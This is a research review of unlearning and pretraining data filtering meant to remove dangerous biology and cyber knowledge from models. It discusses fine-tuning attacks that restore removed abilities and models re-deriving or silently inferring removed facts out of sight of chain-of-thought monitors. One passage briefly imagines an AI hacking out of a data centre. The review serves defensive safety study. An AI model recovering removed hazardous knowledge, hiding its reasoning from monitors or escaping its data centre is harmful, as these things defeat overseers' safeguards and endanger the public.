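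To see how the method scales, Roland and colleagues tested it at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. General performance and virology, the one subject kept, stayed roughly steady, while performance on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. Filtered models showed the same pattern. The team suggests that small models mostly learn general language, which helps with every subject, while larger models learn more from each subject's own text and so lose more without it. The team ran the two largest sizes only once. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score was unexpectedly high because the team had changed a detail of the training procedure without adjusting the other settings.

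Removed subjects also became harder to recover as models grew, but the test became easier to withstand because the attacker always had 0.5 million tokens while the training text grew with the model. The attacker's data equaled about 22% of the size of a subject's original text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. The trend shows that a fixed amount of data is less effective against a larger model, but an attacker may be able to collect more.

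### What prediction loss leaves out

The GRAM results all measure how well a model predicts text. Nobody tested whether the models could complete a task in virology or write a working Lisp program, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models. Rathi and Radford tested token filtering somewhat more directly, with exam questions, but these measure knowledge rather than composite skills.

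Prediction loss is also a poor measure of whether removal was narrow. Suppose only five tokens in a 1,000-token article on Wilson disease state the facts that a doctor needs. If removing those facts raised the loss on each of the five by 4 units, the average loss would rise by only 0.02. A model could also become much worse at predicting medical prose and still retain the fact that copper is the cause. Roland and colleagues shaded individual words in three short examples by their increase in loss, and the increase was mainly on specialist terms and hardly at all on grammar. That is encouraging, but they chose the examples to illustrate the effect, and a specialist term isn't necessarily an enabling specific.

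The value of matching filtering also depends on what the filter removed. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the labels came from the source of each dataset, such as a collection of virology papers, so many general web articles on viruses and computer security probably stayed in every model's training text. In a single run with 200 million parameters, GRAM's compute ratio on removed subjects was still 0.69. Much of that remaining ability is ordinary English, but some may be knowledge of the subjects themselves.

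The removed material was also far broader than enabling specifics. Turning off the virology module takes away what a model learned from virology papers, including much that vaccine researchers would need. A narrower module could be trained only on papers that teach particular techniques, but it would have less text to learn from. When Roland and colleagues divided a fixed amount of story text among 20 topics instead of 4, the topics still separated, but removal became somewhat weaker. They also cite concurrent work by Ghosal and colleagues that confines many individual facts to removable weights. That is closer to removing only the enabling specifics, but the work covers only one model size.

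## How narrow can the removal be and still reduce the danger?

Removing only the enabling specifics should do little damage to the model's performance on harmless tasks, but the model may keep enough knowledge to do the dangerous task anyway. Data filtering is a good way to study this trade-off because researchers can compare a model trained on all the text with one trained on everything except a chosen part. The main experiments removed between about 0.1% and almost 10% of the training data.

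### A third less, or three points less

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful documents from the training data of a medium-sized model. It answered 30.8% of WMDP questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered text. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

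The filtered model therefore lost one-third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, or 2.9 percentage points. If each model guesses blindly whenever it can't answer a question, the unfiltered model could answer about 11.6% of the questions without guessing and the filtered model about 7.7%.

Both scores are so close to chance that small errors matter. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points for each score. If these margins are independent standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. The bigger problem is that the unfiltered model had so little knowledge that the experiment can't show whether the same filter would remove a third of the knowledge from a model that could answer most of the questions.

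The filter did not significantly reduce performance on any of the harmless tests, which covered prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology. When Chen and colleagues made it stricter, performance fell mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology, as expected, since these subjects overlap with the removed text. They don't report how much text the filter removed, so it isn't clear how narrow the removal was.

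### Removing one document in twelve

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a similar biology experiment in much more detail. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and instructions. This second stage is called annealing.

The "strong" filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. The "weak" filter did the same in the first stage, but during annealing a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and returned some to the training data.

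| | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, first stage | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, annealing | 0% | 4.96% | 9.36% |
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| WMDP biology, guessable questions excluded | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| WMDP biology, choices hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |

The three WMDP scores differ partly because guessing strategies work on the test. Someone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% on the full biology test, more than either filtered model did. O'Brien and colleagues therefore excluded 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the choices alone. In the version with hidden choices, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the answers.

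Chen and colleagues calculate that the weak filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance on the full test, 51% without the guessable questions, and 84% with the answer choices hidden. About half of the advantage therefore remained on the multiple-choice questions. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same experiments, describes the best filters as reducing WMDP scores to nearly random chance, which is accurate only for the version with hidden choices.

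When O'Brien and colleagues gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra practice with multiple-choice tests, both gained about two points and the gap between them remained. This suggests that the filtered models' lower scores were not just due to less familiarity with the format.

The weak filter left the MMLU score almost unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues also tracked high-school and college biology separately, and a co-author later reported no notable loss there. But this measure excluded virology and medical genetics because they overlap heavily with WMDP. Those two are also among the harmless subjects where filtering is most likely to hurt performance, so the result is weak evidence of how useful the models would be to a virologist.

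The filters also removed much text unrelated to weapons. A random sample of documents removed by the weak filter included a study of patients with hepatitis B, an article about a basketball tournament cut short by the Covid pandemic, and a translation exercise that mentioned drought. Removing text like the hepatitis study could damage harmless knowledge that a narrow method should keep, such as how to recognise the disease.

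In the first stage alone, the filters removed about 34.5 million documents. The experiment therefore shows that a model can lose a lot of text about infection and disease with little effect on its average score across many subjects, but not that removing a few specifics would reduce WMDP scores as much. EleutherAI expects better filters to achieve better results while removing far less text. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much narrower filter, which removed 0.94% of documents in the first stage and 2.02% during annealing, but their table of benchmark results doesn't include that model.

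### Replacing what the filter removed

A developer might limit the damage by adding harmless text on nearby subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues used the weak filter, they replaced the documents removed from the annealing data with others that contained the listed terms but had passed the classifier, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. The co-author who commented on the biology scores also said that adding more general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge.

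The published scores are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect of replacement. The model with the weak filter scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU than the one with the strong filter, but the weak filter also removed about half as many documents during annealing. Some of the difference may also be noise. Another model that used the classifier in both stages scored 43.9%, about a point lower than the model with the weak filter, even though its filter was less strict.

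Adding false information to the training data of filtered models often raised their WMDP scores instead of lowering them. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite papers so that their advanced biology was wrong, then included these versions in the training data. They suspect that the text made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at guessing. If so, a multiple-choice score can rise without any gain in true knowledge, and part of a filtered model's above-chance score may not reflect knowledge.

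### How well the filtered models resisted retraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on WMDP's biology forget set, which includes the papers the test questions were drawn from. The attack used 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps, while the longest earlier test they list ran for 3,000 steps.

The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one. A model treated with Circuit Breakers after training returned to about the unfiltered model's score with little fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid most of the protection from Circuit Breakers, but it had no effect on the filtered models. These results agree with the retraining results for token filtering and GRAM.

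EleutherAI calls the filtered models "tamper-resistant" rather than "tamper-robust" because it doesn't expect them to withstand unlimited training on good data. The attack text was only about 0.06% the size of the original training data. An attacker who could train for 10,000 steps could probably train for longer, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be finding suitable text. Even WMDP's relatively harmless substitutes were expensive to produce, and truly hazardous material might be harder to assemble.

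That obstacle would probably be smaller after narrower removal. Replacing a tenth of a model's scientific reading would take a large collection of documents, but the facts needed to diagnose Wilson disease fit on one page. An attacker would still have to know which facts were missing, although someone who already knew them all would need the model less.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering might work for dangers that depend on precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't. Precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents can leave a model ignorant. They tested two models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which was trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than the other, and it was more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of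 such behaviour.

### A less favourable account from Anthropic

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained in a post on X in early 2026 why the company had decided that filtering wasn't the right defence against chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that removing only very specific information, such as text directly about these weapons, had "relatively small effects" on what the models could do in those fields. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved these results, but that success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful for science.

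Wei acknowledged that if a model lacked the knowledge, jailbreaking it or stealing its weights wouldn't expose that knowledge. But he expected filtering to become less effective as models used tools to do their own research. He preferred Anthropic's classifiers, which protect a model while people are using it and are easier to update. He didn't rule out filtering in areas with little dual-use knowledge.

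This is probably the most direct challenge to the narrow proposal, because it concerns removing the specifics themselves and comes from someone at a company that trains leading models. But Wei didn't give scores or model sizes or describe the filters, and it isn't clear which of his claims came from experiments and which were predictions.

The *Deep Ignorance* co-author, speaking personally, replied that accounts like this are useful but that people need more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. The co-author asked several questions:

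- Did Anthropic use a simple list of terms or a filter with several stages?
- How much nearby dual-use knowledge did the models lose along with the dangerous abilities?
- Did Anthropic replace the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or fine-tune the models on safe material afterwards?
- Were the tests textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts?
- Did Anthropic run the experiments in full or extrapolate from simpler ones?

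The co-author agreed that it would be hard to make precise cuts with simple filters. Still, a developer might not need that precision if most users have no use for advanced biology. It could give the public a filtered model and, for registered biologists, continue training a copy on the removed text.

Other companies disclose little more about their filtering. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related text for its open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study that found this kind of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. It also notes that developers often don't report how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to compare the result with *Deep Ignorance*.

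### What could reconcile the results

Anthropic's published experiment may not conflict with Wei's account. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is a loss of one-third of the model's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, but someone who wanted to know whether the model was still useful could fairly call the effect small.

The conflict with *Deep Ignorance* also looks smaller when we consider how much text was removed. Wei said that very narrow filtering did little and that more effective filtering would probably have to be broad. O'Brien and colleagues used broad filters and found a large effect. They saw little damage to harmless knowledge but didn't separately measure the advanced subjects where Wei expected the harm. Both could therefore be right. A more precise filter, such as one that labels single words, might still do better than either approach.

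Textbook questions may also understate how much filtering reduces a model's ability to do expert tasks. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the share of answers it knew from about 37% to 22%. If a task needs three such items and they are independent, as in the toy model, the chance of knowing all three falls from about 5% to 1%, a much larger relative drop than on single questions.

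Expert tasks could still show a smaller effect if they depend mainly on general biology, or if the model can work out the missing items when it has time to reason. A developer would need to know which explanation is true, because a better list of specifics could help only in the first case.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and the GRAM experiments showed the same pattern up to 5 billion parameters. So far, this trend counts against model size as an explanation. But those experiments mostly measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could reason their way around missing knowledge. Anthropic's commercial models are probably far larger than any in the published experiments and may be better at filling gaps. The trend could reverse in much more capable models, though these results don't show that it does.

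Anthropic may also have needed a larger reduction. A researcher can call a filter successful if it lowers a score by more than chance would explain, but a company needs to know whether the filtered model could still give someone serious help. O'Brien and colleagues note that Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons. Halving a model's advantage over chance on WMDP wouldn't necessarily resolve that doubt.

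The required reduction also depends on what other defences are available. Anthropic hosts its models and can screen how people use them, so removing only some of the dangerous knowledge may add little protection. Someone who runs an open-weight model can turn off screening, so even partial removal may be worthwhile for those models.

### Viral data in biological models

Models trained on biological sequences allow a cleaner test of narrow removal, because databases label each sequence with the organism it comes from. Scientists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by filling in hidden letters.

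Developers already filter the training data of biological models to make them less useful for designing dangerous viruses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. ESM3-open became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. Researchers later improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the original loss they had reversed.

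Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They used four filters of increasing breadth.

| Proteins removed | Share of training data |
|---|---|
| From virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |
| From virus families that infect any organism whose cells have a nucleus | 0.26% |
| From all viruses | 0.88% |
| From all viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |

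In the model with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest, but the resulting increase in loss on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. Loss on other proteins hardly changed. A small cut can therefore have most of the effect of a larger one, which is encouraging for the narrow proposal.

The makeup of the test probably explains part of this result. Over a quarter of its viral proteins came from families that infect humans, compared with about 13% of those in the training data. A test with natural proportions would probably give the narrowest filter less of an advantage. The extra weight on these families is still reasonable, because their proteins are the ones a developer would most want a model to know less about.

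The average also hides large differences between viruses. Among families with enough test proteins to compare, one accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in loss in the largest model trained without viral proteins. It was also the only family for which predictions of the effects of mutations got clearly worse, and predictions for some others barely changed. A developer who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the filter had worked for viruses in general.

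Filtering generally had a larger effect on larger models. The correlation between unfiltered models' predictions about viral mutations and laboratory results rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest. For models trained without viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071, about a third as much. On other proteins, the unfiltered and filtered models improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231, so the filtered models still gained the general ability that comes with size.

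But the effect was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on viral proteins restored the filtered models' average performance on both of Maiwald and colleagues' measures of viral ability, with only a small loss on other proteins. Even for the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing. The cost rose with model size, but it would have to rise much further to deter a serious attacker.

Fine-tuning on related harmless data that the filter had allowed could also restore some of the lost ability. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its predictions about viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which still performed better than the filtered one. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, ordinary Wikipedia text had not helped the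 filtered language models.

Lack of data is also a weaker obstacle here, because most relevant protein sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing. Suitable text is therefore likely to be the greater expense for someone attacking a language model.

Maiwald and colleagues found that models mostly needed data from a virus family to do well on its proteins, and that training on other families didn't readily make up for missing data. However, they trained each model only once, used a single design, and measured performance on viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. Language models may be better at filling such gaps because text explains how facts relate to one another, so a model may still be able to deduce a missing fact from those that remain.

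## Can a model work out the missing specifics by inference?

Re-derivation means recovering a removed item by reasoning from what the language model still knows. In the toy model, r is the chance that this succeeds, and removing the specifics works well only when r is low. The value of r depends on whether the item follows from other facts and on how good the language model is at finding the connections.

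### When a forgotten fact still follows from others

Suppose a model forgets that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. It still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, so anyone who asks for those two facts can work out the third. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use this family to introduce a stricter standard of forgetting. They write each fact as a triple, such as (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross), and each rule of inference as a pattern:

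(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y).

The deductive closure of a set of facts contains those facts and everything that follows from them under the rules, however many steps it takes. A model has deeply unlearned a fact only if the fact lies outside the deductive closure of what remains. If K is what the model knew, U is what it lost and R is the set of rules, the condition for a target fact k is

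k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

where Ω stands for the deductive closure. A model that has lost only k has unlearned it superficially.

A developer can usually meet this condition in several ways. In this example, the model could forget the target and either who Camila married or who Wyatt's father is, as long as it couldn't infer that second fact from another, such as "Xavier's wife is Camila". Wu and colleagues call a removal minimal if no smaller part of it would meet the condition.

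To test existing methods, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birth years and jobs, and wrote 48 rules for deducing relationships. They fine-tuned four models, ranging from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on the facts. Then they tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with each of four unlearning methods. They scored each attempt on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal removal that the model forgot, based on the minimal removal it came closest to completing. Accuracy is the share of the other facts that it kept.

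Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the target text, could remove the target fact alone without much damage. Deep unlearning was much harder, and no method averaged 0.8 or more on both recall and accuracy. Among attempts with a recall of at least 0.8, the best average accuracy was 0.77, so removing a single family relationship also removed over a fifth of the other facts. Most of the damage was to facts close to the target. With gradient ascent on the two largest models, accuracy was above 0.8 for biographical facts but only about 0.6 for family relationships.

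Even a recall of 0.8 is a lenient standard. If the model retains at least one fact from every minimal set whose removal would block the inference, the target still follows from the facts that remain.

The models were small and had learned the families through fine-tuning, so the numbers are a poor guide to current models and to knowledge from pretraining. Wu and colleagues also applied the rules themselves to the facts each model kept, rather than asking the model to deduce the target. Their results therefore show what a perfect reasoner could deduce from those facts, but a real model might miss the connection.

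A real model might also make useful guesses that strict deduction doesn't allow. If Wyatt were Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, Camila would be his stepmother and the rule would give the wrong answer. Most inferences outside mathematics are fallible in this way. An attacker may be satisfied with a conclusion that is probably right, so a fact outside the deductive closure isn't necessarily safe.

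*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduced UGBench, a benchmark that tests inference in the opposite direction. A model that has forgotten that Prince William is Prince Charles's son should also have trouble answering "When is Prince Charles's son's birthday?" Other questions in the benchmark rephrase the original, reverse the relation or use another name for the same person.

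The team tried 13 unlearning methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. On questions that needed one extra step of reasoning, the model scored above 97 out of 100 with ten of the methods and above 80 with the other three. A model trained only on the facts to be kept scored 49. The team then tested a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Unlearning lowered its score to 52–67 on the original questions, but only to 72–74 on the reasoning questions.

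These results are better evidence that the models retained the facts than that they re-derived them. A model needs the forgotten fact to take the extra step, unless it has memorised the answer to the whole question. Wang, Jing and colleagues also found that, after gradient ascent, the correct answer still became one of the most likely next words in the models' middle layers. UGBench is therefore closer in purpose to Deeb and Roger's retraining test.

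### The cheapest premises to remove

To prevent re-derivation, a developer has to remove at least one fact from every set that implies the target. Each removal also loses some harmless value, and removing the fewest facts may not lose the least. Suppose the target follows from A and B, from A and D, or from E and F. Removing A and E blocks all three inferences, but removing B, D and E could lose less if A has many harmless uses.

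| Fact | A | B | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless value lost | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

No single fact lies on all three routes, so the developer must remove at least two. Of the pairs that break every route, A and E do the least damage to harmless tasks when removed, with a total of 7. Removing B, D and E also breaks every route, and the total damage is only 4. Fact A might be ordinary physiology that many harmless tasks use, while B and D are details that few people need.

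Now suppose that a model with the same facts but stronger reasoning finds another route to the target, through G and H, whose removal would carry penalties of 6 and 7. The developer has to remove G as well, which raises the total penalty from 4 to 10. If the developer doesn't know about the new route and makes only the original removal, the penalty is still 4, but the stronger model can reach the target.

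A fact can be inferred by far more routes than this. For over half of the facts in the invented families, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal removals. Finding the best one can require an impractical amount of computation, so they used an approximate search.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate the choice. The method, DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts), represents people and things as points and facts as links between them. Suppose a model should forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two characters in the Harry Potter novels, are siblings.

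1. DUMIC asks the model for facts about Ron and follows the links outwards until it reaches Ginny, for example through their father Arthur. It also looks for relevant names in the model's internal activations, since the model may not mention every connection in its answers.
2. Another language model judges whether each chain of facts really supports the target. DUMIC discards the chains that don't, along with any that contain a fact the original model doesn't know.
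3. DUMIC finds the cheapest set of links that breaks every remaining chain. This is the minimum-cut problem, which computers can solve quickly. An ordinary unlearning method then removes those facts together with the target.

Unlike the example above, DUMIC treats removing a fact as a greater loss when the model is more confident about it. A model can be very confident about trivia and unsure of something doctors need, so confidence is a rough measure of a fact's value for harmless work. A developer who wanted to protect that work would have to estimate each fact's value separately.

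Wang, Niu and colleagues tested the method on two models with about 30 billion parameters each, using the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting chains. The table gives their results with gradient ascent. The first score is 0 if the supporting chains are as strong as before and 1 if all of them are broken.

| Model | Facts removed | Chains broken | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
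|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| | Target only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| | Target and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| | Target and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma4-31B | None | 0 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| | Target only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| | Target and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Target and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

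Removing every supporting fact destroyed Gemma's performance on the reasoning test. The minimum cut avoided this, but it left many of the chains usable. On Qwen, the cut broke nearly as many chains as the full removal and did slightly less damage.

Removing only the target broke most of Qwen's chains too. The score doesn't count the target itself, so gradient ascent must have damaged supporting facts it wasn't meant to remove. Some of the apparent deep forgetting is therefore a side effect of imprecise unlearning.

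The method also became less effective as the list of targets grew. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang, Niu and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed more of the chains for the added targets. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains for the original 100 targets, while a search of a reference graph built from the novels found 2,794. A developer with thousands of enabling specifics to remove would face this problem on a much larger scale, and nobody has a complete graph of the field.

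### Three ways to stop an inference

A general argument against unlearning is that a model can infer a removed fact from the facts that remain. If A and B together imply C, and the model can reason, a developer who wants it to lose C can remove A or B, disable the model's ability to infer, or block only the inference from A and B to C. According to the argument, each option fails. Harmless tasks require A and B, and a model that can't infer is useless. Neural networks also tend to learn simple general patterns, so it is hard to teach them a single exception that holds up under new prompts or fine-tuning.

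The argument is right about disabling inference. Making a model reason badly does make a dangerous task harder for it, but it also makes nearly every harmless task harder, as the toy model showed.

Blocking one inference would also leave the model knowing A and B, so users could ask for each separately and draw the conclusion themselves. The block would mainly stop users who couldn't make the connection. There might be many of them in a technical field, but they would get past the block as soon as somebody explained the connection to them.

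The case against removing A or B is weaker. It rests on the assumption that harmless work needs both premises, but the damage from losing one can range from almost none to severe. In the lettered example, the developer blocked three routes with a total loss of 4 by choosing premises that few tasks needed. Many of the premises behind an enabling specific are probably specialised too, and a developer can remove those with little effect on harmless work. That developers can unlearn clusters of facts with few connections to anything else is already part of the argument.

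Models become more able to infer the missing specifics as their reasoning improves. A weak reasoner needs premises close to the conclusion, which tend to be specialised, while a stronger one can use more general facts that ordinary science or programming also relies on. If it can infer the specifics from those facts alone, then removing the premises also removes general ability, and no narrow removal can prevent the inference.

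Monitoring the chain of thought, which could reveal a model rebuilding what it lost, works only if the model writes the steps down.

### Inference without visible steps

Models can sometimes combine facts from separate training documents without having the documents in the prompt or writing out the steps. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on text stating that Pangolin, an invented chatbot, replied in German. When they later prompted the model to act as Pangolin, it replied in German, although the training text had only described this behaviour.

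*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) examines whether a model could recover censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training data. In one of its five tasks, a model was fine-tuned on distances between known cities and an unnamed one, which can be identified only by combining several distances. Afterwards the model could state that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about it, with no examples in the prompt and no chain of thought. The paper reports that this ability was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

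A later paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), tested whether models could infer the source of a behaviour from examples of it. The models first learned facts about several invented chatbots, then trained on examples of how one of them behaved. GPT-4o could sometimes infer which chatbot had produced the examples, but it failed for some behaviours. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability.

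This is a particular concern for data filtering. A filter might remove every sentence that links Wilson disease to copper but keep a diet sheet that tells patients to avoid shellfish, liver and nuts. All of these are rich in copper, so a model could infer the link during training, before anyone asked it to reason. In the toy model, that raises both r and q, the chance that the model has already learned a specific. Monitoring the chain of thought wouldn't help, because the model would recall the fact without having to work it out.

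The experiments probably make the task easier than it would be in practice. Every example in the unnamed city's training set gave a distance to that city in the same form, while hints in pretraining text are scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* remained much worse at biology even though they had read a great deal of related text. But those models were small, and even GPT-4o is now old. Since the larger model did better in the abduction experiment, current models may pick up more of the hints.

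### What reasoning alone cannot supply

Some facts can't be inferred from anything else that a person or a model could know. The gene behind Wilson disease, for example, is on chromosome 13. Someone who had forgotten this could rule out the sex chromosomes, because the disease is inherited in the same way in men and women. That leaves 22 candidates, and nothing in biological theory makes chromosome 13 more likely than the others. The gene's location is an accident of evolution that had to be discovered by observation.

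Forgetting a result that follows from theory makes little lasting difference to someone who still knows enough to derive it. For example, a programmer who has forgotten the formula for adding the whole numbers from 1 to n can recover it in a minute by pairing the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on.

Many enabling specifics probably lie between these examples. Theory may reduce the possibilities to a handful, but the model then needs an observation to tell which is right. If it can make that observation easily, for instance by running a program, it can find the right one by trial and error, as agents seem to do in some security tasks. Otherwise it has to guess, and guessing becomes much less useful when a task needs several specifics at once. With two independent facts like the chromosome, each with 22 equally likely answers, the chance of guessing both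 correctly is 1 in 484.

Roger's *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes virology as very hard to rediscover, and known classes of software vulnerability as feasible to rediscover with enough thought. Most facts about an AI's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory that built it, are also very hard to rediscover, while persuasion strategies and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) are feasible.

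The difference between arbitrary facts and consequences of theory explains most of this sorting. Viruses evolved, and many of their details could easily have been different, which is consistent with the protein models' trouble with missing virus families. Computers were designed by people, and any model that can program has already learned the rules they follow. A class of vulnerability follows from those rules, so someone who understands how a program stores and checks its data may be able to find it by thinking about what could go wrong.

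Biology and cybersecurity each include some specifics that a model could infer and others that it couldn't. Parts of biology follow from chemistry and physics, so a model with good general knowledge may work them out without help. In cybersecurity, a flaw in a particular product depends on the details of its code, which a model can't deduce, although it may be able to find the flaw by reading the code. A developer would therefore have to sort individual items rather than whole fields.

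Roger also suggests replacing knowledge with false information. A good reasoner might notice that a premise is missing, but a false premise can lead it to a wrong conclusion that looks sound. An AI trying to hack its way out of a data centre would struggle if 90% of the vulnerabilities it knew were fake, especially if a failed attempt alerted someone. However, the simplest version of the idea failed in Deeb and Roger's experiments, and adding false biology often raised the filtered models' test scores in *Deep Ignorance*.

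The sorting is a 2024 judgement rather than an experimental finding, and models have since become far better at long chains of reasoning.

### Deriving what nobody has published

An unsolved mathematical problem resembles a perfectly unlearned fact, because no training document contains the answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 conjectures left by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

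Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets, different set-ups and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, at a total cost of over $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by October 29, 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

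The models Epoch tested had knowledge cutoffs no later than June 2026, before anyone had solved any of these conjectures, so they couldn't have memorised the solutions. Without that precaution, a remembered solution could be mistaken for a derived one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had actually found existing solutions in the literature.

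At least one current model can therefore work out results that it never read and that experts had failed to find. This is evidence that r is not close to zero for everything that follows from theory. The low success rate is not very reassuring, because the problems were chosen for their difficulty. People have already discovered the enabling specifics a developer would want to remove, and some of those discoveries were probably much easier than settling a famous conjecture.

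But mathematics favours re-derivation more than almost any other subject. The premises are all available, and Epoch gave the models algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. Checking an answer also takes very little effort. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in one attempt out of three. If it can check its answers, ten independent attempts give it about a 98% chance of finding the right one and recognising it. Without a way to check, about seven of the ten answers will be wrong, and the model may not be able to tell which.

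Repeated attempts helped Astra, which solved two of its five problems in only one of three tries. In both cases, the Lean checker identified the proof that worked. A model that had lost a laboratory protocol would have no equivalent checker. Each attempt might take weeks of work, and a failure could come from the protocol, the materials or the person's technique.

The checking isn't completely automatic even in mathematics. According to SiliconANGLE, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question. For this benchmark, people had prepared the statements in advance. An unlearned model would often start without one and, as *SkillsBench* suggested, might not detect the gap.

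Requiring a formal proof also makes the task harder in one respect. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model might therefore have found the right argument for some of the other conjectures but reached the spending limit before formalising it. The official 3% score is best read as the rate at which Astra could both find and fully formalise a proof for $300.

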